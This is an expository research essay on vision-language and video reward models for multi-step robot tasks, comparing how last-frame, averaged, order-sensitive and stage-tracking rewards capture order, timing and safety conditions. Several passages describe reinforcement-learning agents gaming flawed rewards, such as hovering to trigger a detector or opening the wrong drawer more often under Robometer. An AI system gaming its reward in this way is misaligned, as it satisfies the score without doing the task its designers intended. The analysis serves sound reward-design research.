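A detector that is right in 99.9% of frames would still move the machine forward by mistake in nearly two out of five 500-frame episodes. An average of frame scores is far less sensitive to a single error. If scores run from 0 to 1, one wrong frame in 500 changes the average by at most 0.002. The machine can represent order because one moment affects everything that follows, but this also means that a single error can affect the rest of the episode.

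A designer could require several detections in a row. If the error rate is 1% per frame, requiring three in a row lowers the chance of a false advance in 500 frames from 99% to about 0.05%. But the machine then misses more real presses. Suppose a press lasts three frames and the detector recognises it in 80% of frames. Requiring one detection catches 99% of presses, while requiring three in a row catches only 51%.

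Real errors also tend to cluster. A shadow or reflection that looks like a pressed button can last for dozens of frames, so waiting for three detections in a row gives little protection. Reinforcement learning makes this worse. If holding the gripper above the red button triggers the detector and is easier than pressing it, the agent is likely to learn to hover there.

Research on robust reward machines includes *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), which concerns learning the machine itself when reports of events are unreliable.

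### Reading the stage from the current scene

Another way to avoid permanent errors is to work out the stage again from every image. Hung, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *VICtoR*, built a reward for multi-step robot tasks that does this:

1. GPT-4 splits the instruction into stages. It lists the object states expected in each stage, such as "the drawer is closed", and the motions needed to complete it.
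2. An object detector finds each object in the image, and a classifier determines its state.
3. The program selects the stage whose listed states all match. If none matches, it selects the first stage.
4. A model based on CLIP identifies the current motion and estimates how far it has progressed.

The results combine into a single number for overall progress, φ, and the reward is the change in φ from one image to the next. A false reading therefore does harm only until the next correct reading cancels it.

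The table shows success rates on the five simulated tasks with more than one stage. LOReL, one of the other rewards, compares the first and current images with the instruction.

| Task | LIV | LOReL | VICtoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, then turn on a light | 0% | 33.1% | 66.1% |
| Open a box, then pick up a block | 0% | 35.1% | 96.4% |
| Open a drawer, then put a block in it | 0% | 0% | 30.6% |
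| Turn on a light, open a drawer, reach a block | 0% | 35.0% | 70.9% |
| Open a box, turn on a light, pick up a block | 0% | 28.9% | 57.7% |

Here LIV had been trained on full-length videos of the tasks, so its failure is more informative than in the RoboLongR comparison. It worked well on single stages, with 99.9% success at opening the box and 66.7% at opening the drawer, but the robot never succeeded when it had to combine stages.

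Most of VICtoR's advantage seems to come from detailed feedback within each stage. On the box-and-block task, the success rate was 22.8% when the reward tracked only the stage, 29.7% when it also tracked the current motion, and 96.4% when it also tracked progress within that motion. These results may be somewhat inflated, because Hung and colleagues used a perfect object detector during policy training to save time.

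These tasks don't test order, even though their names contain "then". The simulator counts the first task as a success if the drawer is open and the light is on, whichever happened first. VICtoR's reward doesn't test order either, because the undiscounted changes in φ add up to its last value minus its first, as in MineCLIP's Delta formula. Turning on the light before opening the drawer may delay the credit, but both orders end in the same scene and earn the same total reward.

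VICtoR would fail to track progress with the spring-loaded buttons. Pressing the red button could move VICtoR to the second stage, but once the button comes back up, the object states match the first stage again and the agent loses the credit it just gained. VICtoR's own light switch avoids this because the light stays on, showing that the switch was pressed.

VICtoR can detect a skipped step when the omission leaves visible evidence. Hung and colleagues gave it an instruction to turn on a light, open a drawer and then reach a block, along with a video of a robot going straight to the block. LIV's score rose as if the task were going well, while VICtoR's score reflected that the robot hadn't touched the light or drawer. This is a single example, but it fits the way the reward works.

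### Learning stages from annotated videos

In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) used human annotations to train a network to recognise stages. Their main task was folding a T-shirt. The time a robot needs to flatten the shirt varies widely, so progress labels based only on elapsed time can range from 0.2 to 0.8 for a fully flattened shirt.

SARM replaces elapsed time with fixed shares for each stage. Annotators mark where the stages begin and end, and the program calculates the average share of time that each one takes. The label for a frame is

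progress = shares of all earlier stages + share of this stage × fraction of this stage completed

In one set of recordings, picking up the shirt and moving it to the centre each took 5% of the time, flattening it took 25%, folding it 55%, and putting it away 10%. A flattened shirt is therefore labelled 0.35, however long the flattening took. Halfway through the folding, the label is 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.63.

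One part of SARM's network predicts the stage, and another uses that prediction to estimate progress within it. Training also includes rewound videos, as in ReWiND. In one test, SARM and other rewards sorted 36 robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM got 35 right, compared with 27 for ReWiND and 24 for LIV. On a second task, unloading dishes, SARM led ReWiND by only 30 to 28.

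In one failed attempt, the robot crumpled a nearly folded shirt and then put it in the corner where finished shirts belong. ReWiND gave this result a high score, while SARM's estimate reflected the lost progress. The unfolded shirt was still in view, so a model did not need a long memory to recognise the problem.

SARM mainly used its score to choose which parts of the demonstrations a robot should copy. Passages where the score rose quickly counted for more in training. The resulting policy succeeded in 10 of 12 trials starting from a flat shirt and 8 of 12 starting from a crumpled one. Weighting the demonstrations with ReWiND's score gave 6 and 3 successes, and copying all of them equally gave 1 and 0. These differences are large, although the samples are small. Since the robot was imitating recordings, though, it had little opportunity to find behaviour that would earn a high score without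 doing the task.

SARM takes the first frame of the episode and eight more frames spaced one second apart. A person needs one to three minutes to fold a crumpled shirt, so most of the episode is outside this window. The method still works because the shirt shows which stage comes next. In the button example, a press of the red button ten seconds earlier would not appear in the images, and the first frame would only show both buttons up. A successor, *SARM2* (2026), extends the method to many tasks by classifying each moment into one of 22 kinds of basic action, which reduces the need to annotate every new task.

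A reward machine can also include rules for withdrawing credit, like those Liang and colleagues wrote for their robot videos. For the drawer, the designer could add a transition from "object inside" back to "waiting for object" if the drawer is open and empty. This would also let the machine recover from a false detection of the object while the drawer is still open. The designer can't add such a transition for the red button, because nothing in the scene shows whether the earlier detection was correct.

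## Which procedural goals escape both kinds of reward

A better vision model would fix some of these failures but not others. Comparing the reward's inputs for two episodes that it should score differently shows which kind a failure is. If the inputs are identical, the scores will be identical however good the model is, so the failure is a limit of representation. If the inputs differ but the model still scores them wrongly, the failure is a weakness of the model, and better training may help.

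Four simplified rewards cover most of the possibilities: a last-frame score, a clip model that averages its frames, a clip model that can use frame order, and a stage tracker. Both clip models receive frames from the whole episode, an advantage over models like MineCLIP, whose window is too short to relate events that are far apart.

### Outcomes and movements

Suppose the goal is an open cupboard, and one episode ends with the door open while another ends with it shut. The final image shows which episode succeeded, so a last-frame score, an order-sensitive model and a tracker can all represent this goal. Averaging over frames can still fail, because if the second episode is the first played backwards, the two have the same average. Averaging works better when the agent stays in the finished state for much of the clip.

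Current models also misjudge visible outcomes. Liang and colleagues collected robot attempts with the right motion but no effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper, and attempts that broke the instruction, for example by using the wrong object. Three of their evaluators scored at least half of these failures as high as the median complete attempt at the same task, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Robometer scored few of them that high.

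A goal can depend on the direction of a movement that ends where it began. If a robot turns a handle through a full circle, the clockwise and anticlockwise episodes can contain the same frames, including the last one. A score based on the last frame or on an average of the clip is then the same for both. An order-sensitive model can distinguish them because the handle passes the right-hand side first in one episode and the left-hand side first in the other. A tracker needs only a detector for the handle's position and a memory of the previous position.

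Both methods need enough frames. With one frame per half turn, a turning handle appears at the top, the bottom and the top again in either direction, so even a perfect order-sensitive model gets the same input. With enough frames, any remaining failure to tell the directions apart comes from the model. I3D's results on reversed clips show that a video network can learn direction, but the video-text models in *Paxion* did little better than guessing.

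### Steps that leave no trace

The two spring-loaded buttons are the clearest example of reversible steps. Only an order-sensitive model or a tracker can distinguish the two orders in which they can be pressed. CLIP and ViCLIP barely beat the baseline on ViSTa's reordered videos, while RoboLongR, which was trained on swapped stages, responded strongly to them.

A prerequisite can also be hidden in the final image. Suppose one robot primes a wall and then paints it, while another only paints it. The final images match, but only the first episode contains frames of the primer, so an averaged clip could separate the two. However, averaging can't show whether a step was later undone, so it could not separate storing an object in a drawer from putting it in and taking it out again.

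A tracker that only moves forward makes the same mistake. Liang and colleagues compared two ways of giving credit to real robot attempts. One kept credit for every completed action, and the other followed the state of the task. The two methods ended at different values in more than a third of the attempts, so the rules for withdrawing credit often affect the result.

Some goals fix only part of the order. Suppose a robot must press three spring-loaded buttons, with red before green and blue at any time. Three of the six possible orders are correct:

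- red, green, blue
- red, blue, green
- blue, red, green

If a task requires pressing three buttons once each, and green must come after a particular one of the others, three of the six possible orders are correct. Scoring the last frame or averaging over the clip gives all six orders the same score. An order-sensitive model could give high scores to only the three correct orders, but a single demonstration shows just one of them, and training on swapped demonstrations can teach the model to reject the other two. A tracker needs six states, one for each set of presses that can occur without breaking the rule, and a seventh for pressing green too early.

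The evidence on partial orders is indirect. RoboLongR's lead over ReWiND was smaller on tasks with a flexible order, and wrongly penalising acceptable orders may be one reason.

### Counting and timing

Two short presses and one long press can produce the same frames in different orders. An averaged clip can represent what share of the episode the button is down, so it can check the total time but not the number of presses. A tracker can count presses up to any fixed number, and it can measure time if it also counts steps.

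Timing can matter even when the order of events is the same. Taking a pill at 8:00, 16:00 and midnight follows the care robot's schedule, but taking one at 8:00, 9:00 and midnight does not. Both days have the same three events in the same order, so a model must represent the gaps between events to tell the days apart. A tracker that only counts pills could not tell them apart either.

The best of the 34 models that Liu and colleagues tested answered 31% of the counting questions correctly, while people answered 82% of a sample correctly. Across all question types, the figures were 40% and 84%. People could therefore find enough evidence in most of the videos, so the gap between models and people mainly reflects what input the models received and how well they used it.

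### Events the model never receives

Suppose a robot presses a button for one second during a two-minute episode, and a program samples 32 evenly spaced frames from the episode. The frames are 120/32 = 3.75 seconds apart. If the press is equally likely to happen at any time, the chance that a frame shows it is about 1/3.75, or 27%. In the other 73% of cases, the model's only evidence of the press is how the arm moves before and after it.

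An order task is harder because the frames must show both presses. If the times of the presses are independent, the chance that the frames show both is roughly the square of the chance that they show a given one.

| Frames in two minutes | Gap between frames | Chance of seeing one press | Chance of seeing both presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 s | 7% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.75 s | 27% | 7% |
| 64 | 1.9 s | 53% | 28% |
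| 120 | 1 s | 100% | 100% |

Sparse frames also make it hard to tell how long an action lasted. With 32 frames, a five-second press appears in one or two of them and a ten-second press in two or three. If two frames show the button down, the press could have lasted five seconds or ten.

More frames help some models. Liu and colleagues raised the sampling rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from one frame per second to five, and its accuracy rose from 26.9% to 38.3%, but at 16 frames per second it was 36.6%. Qwen3.5-27B improved only from 24.1% at one frame per second to 25.7% at 16. They also raised the limit on the total number of frames, so the gains don't come from the sampling rate alone.

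Choosing frames by their relevance to the question covered fewer important events than spacing them evenly. Of 609 important events, 64 evenly spaced frames covered 582, while two selection methods covered between 559 and 567. A program has to identify which moment matters before it can choose the right frame, and a brief event may not appear relevant until the model has interpreted it.

A tracker that examines every frame can catch a button press that a sparsely sampled clip misses, but not one hidden behind the robot's arm. A second camera or an electrical signal from the button could supply the missing evidence. Liang and colleagues tested five evaluators with separate inputs for several cameras, and all five did better with a poor main view and two other cameras than with a single sufficient view.

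### Conditions that must hold throughout

Some instructions forbid an event at any point during the task. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must lift a lid and place it on a table without hitting a bowl. If the lid knocks the bowl but the bowl settles back into place, the final image can match that of a careful attempt, so a score based only on the last frame can't detect the collision.

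Averaging a clip's frames gives the collision little weight, even if a frame shows it. Suppose safe frames score 0.25 and the collision scores 0.20. One collision frame out of 32 lowers the average by only 0.0016, so an agent could make up the loss by reaching the table slightly sooner. A rule that gives the whole episode zero after any collision would prevent this. Such a rule is a very simple tracker with one bit of memory.

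In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied faults of this kind in episodes that achieved their goals. They filmed household tasks, mostly with a person holding a grabber that resembled a robot's gripper. The faults included spilling juice while pouring and bumping a pot while moving a spatula. The 175 videos covered 51 tasks and formed 114 test cases, each with two faulty videos and a good one.

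The researchers gave GPT-4V up to 30 frames per video and asked it to describe any undesirable behaviour. Its recall was 69% and its precision only 62%, measured against the faults that people had marked.

GPT-4V's most common error, found in 116 of 262 criticisms, was criticising an event that had not happened. It also sometimes noticed a fault but missed its cause. In one robot experiment, it reported that sauce had dripped from a spoon, but not that the robot should have waited for the sauce to drip back into the jar. On its next attempt, the robot took a different path and still didn't wait.

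The results on good videos are a bigger problem for using this as a reward. GPT-4V found fault with 94% of the good videos and 93% of the faulty ones. A reward of 1 for every video without criticism would have gone to 6% of the good attempts and 7% of the faulty ones, so an agent would learn nothing useful from it. Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision erred in the other direction, accepting 72% of the good videos but also 57% of the faulty ones, and it found only 18% of the marked faults.

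Guan and colleagues also replaced the videos with descriptions written by people. GPT-4, the language model behind GPT-4V, located and explained the fault in 110 of the 114 cases. This task was easier because the descriptions had already picked out the important events, but the result suggests that GPT-4V could judge what counts as careless and failed mainly at detecting it in the videos. When people told GPT-4V which events in its criticisms had not occurred, its precision rose to 98%, but its recall fell to 63%.

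Comparing two videos worked better. GPT-4V preferred the good video to the faulty one 96% of the time. But when given a good video and its mirror image, it rated them equally good only 4% of the time. A reward based on such comparisons could help an agent stop making obvious mistakes, but would then keep giving different scores to equally good attempts.

GPT-4V's results date from January 2024, so they are weak evidence of how well current models see. Tian and colleagues tested three newer rewards on related faults, with different videos and a different measure. The rewards were ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL, which uses a general model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress. Human evaluators had scored attempts by real robots from 0 to 100, and the study measured how often each reward ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the evaluator.

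The rewards agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, and on 52% to 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%. In the lid example, all three gave high scores despite the collision. In another video, the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising while nuts spilled beside a plate.

Part of the disagreement may come from how Tian and colleagues computed the total. They added up the rewards from every step, so a long attempt can get a higher total than a short one of the same quality. This doesn't affect the rising scores during the collision and the spill, because each comes from a single video.

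Tian and colleagues argue that missing force sensors don't explain such errors, because people could judge the same attempts without them. This is a good argument for the faults they tested, but some process goals, such as a limit on force, may need a sensor because a camera can't directly show how hard a gripper squeezes.

Giving GVL written descriptions of failures hardly helped. Adding videos of failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding step-by-step scores for the failures improved it by about 10% on tool use and pouring. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains could be smaller on a new task with no recorded failures.

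Choosing recordings by their scores also lets some careless attempts through. In *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), a reward model chose one robot attempt from each of 60 sets of five. Of these, 45 completed the task, but only 35 did so without a collision, contact with the wrong object or an unnecessary recovery. An additional check raised these numbers to 47 and 42.

### The goals compared

In this table, "no" means a limit that a better vision model cannot remove. A dagger marks an inference from how a method works. Unmarked cells in the middle four columns rest on a definition, a proof, an explicit construction or an experiment. The last column gives measured results.

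| Goal | Last frame | Averaged clip | Order-sensitive clip | Stage tracker | Present models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome with a visible trace | Yes | Only if the averages differ | Yes | Yes | Three evaluators gave many failures the score of a success |
| Direction, with the same start and end | No | No | Yes | Yes† | Video-text models barely beat guessing on reversed clips |
| Order of reversible steps | No | No | Yes† | Yes | CLIP and ViCLIP barely beat the baseline |
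| Prerequisite hidden at the end | No | A skipped step†, but not an undone one | Yes | Yes† | RoboLongR stored the object in 7 of 10 drawer trials |
| Repetition and duration | No | Total time only | Within the limits of its frames† | Yes, up to a fixed count | Best model 31% on counting, people 82% |
| Condition that must hold throughout | Only if a breach leaves a trace† | Yes, but with little weight† | Yes† | Yes | GPT-4V criticised 94% of good videos |
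| Event between sampled frames | No, without a trace | No | No | Yes, if it checks every frame† | More frames helped Gemini much more than Qwen |
| Event out of view | No, without a trace | No | No | Only with another camera or sensor† | Extra cameras helped five evaluators |
| Partial order | No | No | Yes† | Yes | Indirect evidence only |

The "yes" cells for trackers assume correct detectors.

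### What training adds

An error that is rare in recordings can become common during training, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent whatever the reason for the score. This can happen even if the agent doesn't deliberately look for errors.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with wrong objects. A simulated robot had to open the middle of three drawers while the top one was already partly open. The researchers trained it with the score from Robometer, whose parameters stayed fixed. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

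With Robometer as the reward, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. A second reward model, RoboReward, gave much the same result. Anyone who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that training was going well. When the reward came from the simulator's record of true completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change small enough to be due to chance.

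On recordings, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but it scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. The overall figure was high because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

The researchers explain the growth with a standard formula for training that penalises the agent for moving away from its starting policy. Let β be the strength of the penalty and r an episode's reward. For an outcome c, the best policy has

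share after = share before × M_c / M

where M_c is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's episodes with that outcome, and M is the average over all its episodes. When β is large, training changes the policy only a little, and an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all episodes. In the drawer task, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. Both outcomes were well above average, so both grew.

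The same formula, with invented numbers, shows what could happen with the two buttons. Suppose the starting policy presses them in the right order in 10% of episodes, presses them in the wrong order in 2%, and fails to press both in 88%. Under both rewards, incomplete episodes score 0.2 and the right order scores 0.9. The wrong order scores 0.8 under one reward and 0.9 under the other, which is order-blind.

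| Outcome | Before training | Wrong order scores 0.8, β = 0.2 | Wrong order scores 0.8, β = 0.1 | Order-blind, β = 0.2 | Order-blind, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order | 10% | 72% | 92% | 68% | 83% |
| Wrong order | 2% | 9% | 7% | 14% | 17% |
| Incomplete | 88% | 19% | 1% | 18% | 1% |

Even with the reward that scores it lower, the wrong order becomes more common at first, because wrong-order episodes replace incomplete attempts. Stronger training then starts to make it rarer. With the order-blind reward, the right order stays five times as common as the wrong one, so the wrong order approaches one episode in six as training gets stronger. If a model scored the wrong order even slightly higher than the right one, strong enough training would make the wrong order the agent's usual behaviour.

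Luo and colleagues saw a rare preference become dominant in a second task, where the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block with another cube of a similar red nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions. When the wrong cube was in that position, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of episodes.

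The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials. Policies trained with Robometer did so in 24.2%, and policies trained on true completion in 10.0%. Luo and colleagues tested goals defined by objects, not by order, so applying their result to the buttons is an inference, but the formula depends only on the scores and the starting policy.

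Before training, a designer can run the starting policy, label the outcomes and compare the average score of each kind of failure with the average score of the episodes it could replace. In all nine studies, this proposed check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would grow, and seven of those predictions were made before training. The check took 120 to 512 episodes, while a single training run took 5,040.

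The repair for wrong objects would not help with order. After each simulated episode, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, renders the images again and scores the new ones. In the stacking task, this removed the wrong stacks and raised the success rate from 19% to 82%. In the button task, the instruction names both buttons, so the program would leave the episode in which they are pressed in the wrong order unchanged.

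### When the right order is also the easy one

An order-blind reward can produce correct behaviour throughout training if the required order is also the most convenient. Suppose a robot must press a red button and then a blue one. The red button is 10 cm from the arm's starting point, and the blue one is 20 cm further along the same line. Pressing red first takes 30 cm of movement, while pressing blue first takes 50 cm. If the reward is 1 as soon as the robot has pressed both buttons, and the agent discounts it by a factor of 0.99 for every centimetre moved, the discounted reward is 0.74 for the right order and 0.61 for the wrong one.

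Now suppose someone moves the arm's starting point to 10 cm beyond the blue button. Pressing blue first takes 30 cm and pressing red first takes 50 cm, so the two orders swap values. If training continues, the reward pushes the agent towards the wrong order. If training has stopped, the order the agent chooses depends on which rule it learned. "Press red, then blue" and "press the nearest button first" earned the same reward in the original layout, so training did not favour the first rule.

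The stacking experiment shows how much layout can matter. When Luo and colleagues swapped the two cubes, training with the same reward model no longer produced wrong stacks, and success rose to more than 80%. Testing only the swapped layout would not have revealed the fault in the reward.

The check before training can miss an order error for the same reason. If the starting policy never presses blue first, there are no wrong-order episodes to score. A designer can create some by steering the arm by hand or starting it beside the blue button, then compare their scores with those of correct episodes. If the scores are equal, only the layout keeps the agent pressing the buttons in the right order.
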